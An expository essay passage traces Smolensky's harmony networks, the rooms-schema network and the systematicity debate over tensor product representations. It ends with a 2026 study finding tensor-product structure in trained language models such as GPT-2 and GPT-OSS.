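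Some descriptors never occurred together, which would make the weight between them infinite. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided this by giving every combination a probability of 0.00001. Two descriptors that each apply to a fifth of the rooms, but never to the same room, then have a connection of about −8.8. This strongly inhibits having both, but three active units with connections of 4.0 could outweigh it, so the constraint is soft even for descriptors that never occurred together.

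To run the network, the researchers fixed some units at 1. They then repeatedly picked a unit at random and moved it towards 1 if its total input was positive and towards 0 otherwise. The physicist John Hopfield had shown in 1982 that such a network keeps moving towards states that better satisfy its constraints, as measured by a function much like harmony. The rooms network has no temperature and climbs until it reaches a peak of this function. Stopping at a lower peak would be a mistake in the circuit model, but in the rooms network the separate peaks are useful because each is a typical room of one kind. The input determines which one the network reaches.

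In one run, Rumelhart and colleagues fixed the descriptor "oven", along with "ceiling" to indicate that the input described a room. The network first activated "coffee cup" weakly, then "sink" and "refrigerator", and then "small", "toaster" and "coffeepot". It ended with 15 active descriptors that make up an ordinary kitchen, including "stove", "cupboard", "clock" and "telephone". The network's 40 units have more than a trillion possible on-off states, but when the researchers fixed a single descriptor, it always ended in one of five. These were the typical office, living room, kitchen, bathroom and bedroom.

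The peaks also behave like schemas in their details. The five descriptors for size suppress one another, so together they act as a slot that holds one value. The default value is "small" for a kitchen and "medium" for a bedroom. Drapes and windows form a small schema inside the larger ones. The typical office has neither, but if one is present, adding the other improves the fit.

The most interesting run began with both a bed and a sofa. The network settled on a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. A program with separate schemas for bedrooms and living rooms would need another procedure to combine them and revise the default size. The network combined the two kinds of room and adjusted the size through the same process it used for an ordinary kitchen.

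The evidence is weaker than it looks. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had not designed a formal experiment, only a quick way to get reasonable data, and that they had slightly modified the data to emphasize certain points. They did not specify the changes, so it is hard to know how much these contributed to the neat results. They also computed the weights with the formula, although they noted that a network could in principle learn from the 80 descriptions. Finding five peaks is not very surprising, since they had asked for five types of room, but it isn't trivial either, because the formula uses only the descriptors, not the names of the room types.

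The network also falls short of Smolensky's requirement that representations be distributed. "Kitchen" is a pattern over many units, but "oven" and "television" each have a single unit. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen "a rather high level of abstraction". They wrote that in a more realistic network, a television would itself be a pattern that could vary with the room. They also expected such networks to need hidden units in general. The example shows that schemas can arise from connections among simpler concepts, but not that the simpler concepts can arise in the same way. The circuit model has the same limitation, since its features stand for quantities that any physics student could name.

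### Do soft constraints prevent brittleness?

The circuit model supports Smolensky's claim that soft constraints avoid the brittleness of symbolic AI, but only for faulty questions about one circuit. Much larger neural networks have since provided a broader test. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image-recognition network misclassify it. Large language models rarely halt as an old expert system would, which fits Smolensky's prediction, but a small change in the wording of a question can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. These networks are designed differently from harmony networks and do not search for a state of maximum harmony, so they test only the general claim that networks avoid brittleness. The results suggest that networks avoid one form of brittleness, halting on unexpected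 input, but are still prone to errors caused by small changes to the input.

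## Are symbols only approximations?

One can describe the rooms network as if it contained schemas, and the circuit model as if it fired rules in sequence, although the networks contain neither schemas nor rules. Smolensky concluded from such cases in the 1987 essay that symbolic structures give only approximate accounts of thinking, which are useful for description but not necessarily for building detailed formal models. He added that the symbolic level "lacks formal unity" because it is an assortment of such descriptions. Schemas might even be "merely metaphorical" descriptions of a process too subtle to describe precisely.

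### Between eliminativism and implementationalism

This conclusion leaves open how much a theory of the mind needs symbols. Eliminativists hold that the theory can drop symbols because networks explain thinking better without them. Implementationalists hold that a network can think only by implementing a symbol system, so the symbolic theory is exactly right and the network only shows how the hardware works. In his 1988 reply to commentators on *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky rejected both views and called his own view limitivism, which holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realize them only approximately. Two commentators had misread his position in opposite ways. David Touretzky thought that the article defined the eliminativist stance, and Stephen Hanson took it for a strong form of implementationalism.

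If a network implements a program, the program describes it exactly. Limitivism requires a looser relation, which Smolensky called refinement, in which the symbolic laws follow from the network's laws only in certain circumstances and to a certain accuracy. The circuit model obeys Ohm's law in this way, because its answers are guaranteed only if the cooling takes unlimited time. Smolensky listed other limits, such as an infinite number of units or stored patterns that do not overlap at all.

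Smolensky also gave approximate theories more credit in this reply than in the essays. Newton's laws provide the only explanation anyone can work out for most everyday events, and he expected the same of symbolic explanations.

Alan Prince and Steven Pinker objected to the contrast between exact and approximate levels. They argued that two descriptions can each be exact at its own level, and that nobody calls an account of the brain in terms of neurons approximate just because the brain is made of atoms. They also pointed out that modellers often wire networks by hand to get the behaviour that a symbolic theory specifies, so that only the symbolic theory explains the wiring. This is true of the circuit model, whose knowledge atoms came from the equations of electricity. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick doubted that any level has exact laws, since neurons probably realize a network model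 only approximately too. He thought it more important to ask which level has the most informative generalizations.

Smolensky replied that exactness affects what researchers should build. An implementationalist looks for networks that perform the basic operations of Lisp, whereas a limitivist looks for new forms of memory and structure that suit networks. This is a good reason to ask whether the symbolic level is exact, but it doesn't show that the network level is exact.

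### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that no tenable position exists between the extremes. They began with the premise that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think the thoughts made by rearranging its parts. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist who has memorized a phrase book may know one sentence without knowing its rearrangement, but a fluent speaker understands both.

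Their next premise, which explains this fact, is that the mind represents thoughts with structures that have parts, much as sentences have words, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. A mind that can build the first thought about John therefore has what it needs to build the second.

Connectionists then face a dilemma. If a network's representations lack such parts, someone could wire it to represent that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. A network that could represent both would do so by luck, whereas in people the two abilities always go together. If the representations do have parts, and the network's processes respond to their arrangement, then the network implements what Fodor and Pylyshyn call a "classical", or symbolic, system, and connectionism would be a theory of the mind's hardware.

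Distributed representation does not solve the problem. A pattern of features such as "furry" and "small" may represent cats, but it doesn't indicate whether the cats are chasing or being chased. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that symbolic theorists had long used features smaller than concepts, for instance in phonetics, so such features are not evidence for either side.

The problem is severe for the essays because they describe patterns as combining by superposition, which means adding them together. If the vector, or list of numbers, for cats is (1, 0) and the one for dogs is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) in either order. The verb adds the same amount to both sentences, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. A network that represents sentences this way cannot distinguish the two thoughts, let alone guarantee that anyone who has one can have the other.

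John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who invented Lisp, found a similar gap in the rooms network. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a comment on Smolensky's 1988 article, he noted that each of the network's descriptors applies to a single room. The network therefore cannot represent a butler's pantry as the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and adding "between" might require an entirely different network. McCarthy said that such models lack elaboration tolerance, the ability of a representation to take in additional phenomena. His other example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text by adjusting 20,000 connection strengths. A person who hears that Q stands for a "ch" sound in romanized Chinese can apply this immediately, without long retraining.

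Smolensky largely agreed. He wrote that even a slightly harder task usually meant discarding the model, and he blamed this on the immaturity of connectionist representations. He thought a reader would at first handle the Chinese Q by consciously following rules, like the medical student with the fever rule. For relations such as "between", he proposed units that each represent a position combined with a feature of whatever fills it.

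### Tensor product representations

In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), Smolensky had already developed this idea into a general method, the tensor product representation. The method gives every position its own vector, multiplies each element's vector by its position's vector, and adds the results. He later said discussions with Fodor, Pylyshyn and the philosopher Georges Rey had motivated the work.

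Let the position "subject" be (1, 0) and the position "object" be (0, 1). To bind cats to the subject position, multiply each number in the vector for cats by each number in the vector for subject:

$$\text{cats} \otimes \text{subject} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Binding dogs to the object position gives a grid with a single 1 in the lower right corner. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the sums are

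$$\text{cats chase dogs} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different representations, even though the method still adds patterns together. A network can also recover the parts. Multiplying the first grid by the vector for subject gives (1, 0), the vector for cats, and multiplying the second by the same vector gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

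In this simple case, each of the four numbers stands for one word in one position, so the representation is local. The method works equally well with distributed vectors. Let cats and subject both be (1, 1), and let dogs and object both be (1, −1). The sentences become

$$\text{cats chase dogs} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

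No single number stands for a word any more, but the words can still be recovered. Multiplying the first grid by the vector for subject gives (2, 2), which is twice the vector for cats, and multiplying the second gives (2, −2), which is twice the vector for dogs.

The parts become approximate when position vectors overlap. If the vector for object in the original example changes from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the grid for "cats chase dogs" by the vector for subject gives (1, 0.6), which is cats mixed with some dogs. A network could remove the error by multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead. But two columns cannot keep three positions completely separate, so a network that packs many positions into few units will mix them up to some extent. The method therefore fits limitivism well, because the symbols are exact when the vectors do not interfere and become less exact as the interference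 grows.

In *The Constituent Structure of Connectionist Mental States*, Smolensky responded directly to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He argued that a network's representations can have parts without being classical, because the parts may vary with their context. For example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it appears in a cup, with features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. These patterns for coffee are similar enough to do almost the same job as a single symbol, but they aren't identical, as copies of a symbol would be.

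### Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991), a rejoinder first published in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin denied that tensor products have parts in the way classical representations do. When a classical representation occurs, its parts occur too and can have effects, just as the word "cats" appears wherever the sentence "cats chase dogs" is written and can affect a reader. In the distributed example above, however, the units hold only the numbers 2, 0, 0 and 2. One can write these as the sum of "cats as subject" and "dogs as object", or as countless other sums. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the parts belong to the theorist's analysis and cannot cause anything in the network.

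Their other objection was that Smolensky had shown only that a network *can* be systematic. They argued that a theory must explain why systematicity is a law of human thought, and that nothing in connectionism requires a network to use tensor products. This demand is difficult for classical theorists too. A programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "cats" as a subject but rejects it as an object. Symbol manipulation alone does not rule this out, so a classical theorist must also assume that the mind's rules apply to whole categories, such as nouns.

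The dispute continued for years. *On being systematically connectionist* lists several later networks that supposedly met the challenge, but its authors knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded the point in print. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* maintains that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that Smolensky's counterexample does not refute their conclusion.

Smolensky had designed the tensor products himself, and nobody knew whether a network would develop them by learning. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, the 1990 journal version of this work, he judged the learning procedures of the day too weak for language. He expected that if networks did learn language some day, researchers would still need an analysis like his to explain how.

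### A test on trained networks

Smolensky and three colleagues published such an analysis in August 2026. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary trained networks develop tensor product representations without anyone building them in. Their method begins with a guess about the positions a network uses, such as "first letter" or "subject". They then fit the formula

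$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to the network's own vectors. Here $f_i$ is the vector for an element and $r_i$ the vector for its position, while $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's format. Finally, they put the formula's vectors in place of the network's own and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

They started with small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. When the formula identified each letter's position by counting from both ends of the list, the networks still reversed at least 99.98% of the lists correctly. The results were poor when it counted only from the left, and worse when it ignored order. Some plausible guesses therefore fail the test. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, the formula that ignored order worked well.

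The researchers then examined seven language models with public parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They studied the vector each model produces for the full stop at the end of a sentence, and trained a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct the sentence from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors, whether it used the model's vectors or the formula's. For more complex sentences, positions counted from both ends fitted the models' vectors better than grammatical positions did, so these vectors seem to record mainly word order.

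A decoder can find information that the model never uses. The team therefore replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the changing parts of its input in all 25 layers. They did this while the model worked on arithmetic, syllogisms, Python code and three kinds of grammatical exercise. With positions suited to each task, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

They also edited single parts of a representation. Given −2 + 3 × −4, for example, they subtracted the vectors for 3 in its position and added those for 8. The model should then answer −34 instead of −14. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject, so that the model responded to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, accuracy averaged 90.3%.

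The vectors for combinations such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object" usually seem to be related. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a related paper, calls the number of vectors needed to represent every combination separately hopelessly large. McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when they fitted the formula. If the combinations were unrelated, the formula would place the leftover words correctly only by chance, which is one time in six for three words. It did much better than that for almost every network, although not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

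### Are these symbols approximate?

McCoy and colleagues interpret their results as support for limitivism. They think eliminativism is wrong because symbols are central to how the networks represent things. They reject implementationalism because the edits usually work but sometimes fail, which should not happen in a true symbol system.

Their most striking evidence comes from the complex sentences. The decoder perfectly reconstructed 71% of them from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from the formula's vectors, even though it had been trained only on the model's. The researchers infer that the decoder learned to use a symbolic structure in the model's vectors, and that the formula reproduces this structure without the noise that blurs it in the model. They list more training, larger networks and greater numerical precision among the limits that might make the structure exact,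 but do not say which one would.

The comparison shows that the decoder relies on structure of this kind, since it could not otherwise decode the formula's vectors so well. The remaining difference may not be noise, however. A language model uses the vector for a full stop to help predict the next words, so the vector may contain other useful information that makes the sentence harder to decode. The formula also starts from the correct words and positions, while the model has to preserve them through many layers of processing. Some of the failed edits may be due to a wrong guess about positions rather than inexactness in the model.

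The edits answer part of Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder. If the parts of a tensor product were only a theorist's way of writing a sum, there would be no reason to expect that exchanging one would change the model's answer in just the right way. It also matters how the vectors are divided. In two of the grammatical exercises, edits that respected sentence structure succeeded, while edits that followed word order alone mostly failed. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that each edit changes every number in a vector, so the units' activations are still the cause. But a word in a computer's memory also affects the machine only through its voltages.

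Their demand for a law is harder to meet. Tensor product structure appeared in several very different kinds of network, which suggests that it was not due to chance. However, it appeared because the training tasks required order, and the sorting networks did not use it. McCoy and colleagues also acknowledge that networks often fail to use known words in new positions. In one earlier experiment, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. The researchers suggest that a network may develop systematic representations only for combinations that appeared in its training, a more limited ability than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed for people.

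The essays and the 2026 paper both treat symbols as approximate but give them very different roles. In the essays, symbolic descriptions are a loose assortment, and networks provide the precise theory. In the 2026 paper, one symbolic formula describes the representations of many networks closely enough to replace those representations. This result is hard to reconcile with the essays' claim that the symbolic level lacks formal unity, at least for tasks like those McCoy and colleagues chose, which a simple symbolic program could perform perfectly. They note that much of ordinary language is not like that.

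The formula also covers only part of the essays' subject. It describes the structure of a network's representations, but the researchers leave open how the network produces them and how later layers use them. Smolensky's original claim was about the laws by which one mental state leads to the next. A network could represent "cats chase dogs" in an almost perfectly symbolic form and still draw conclusions from it by a process that no symbolic rule describes exactly.
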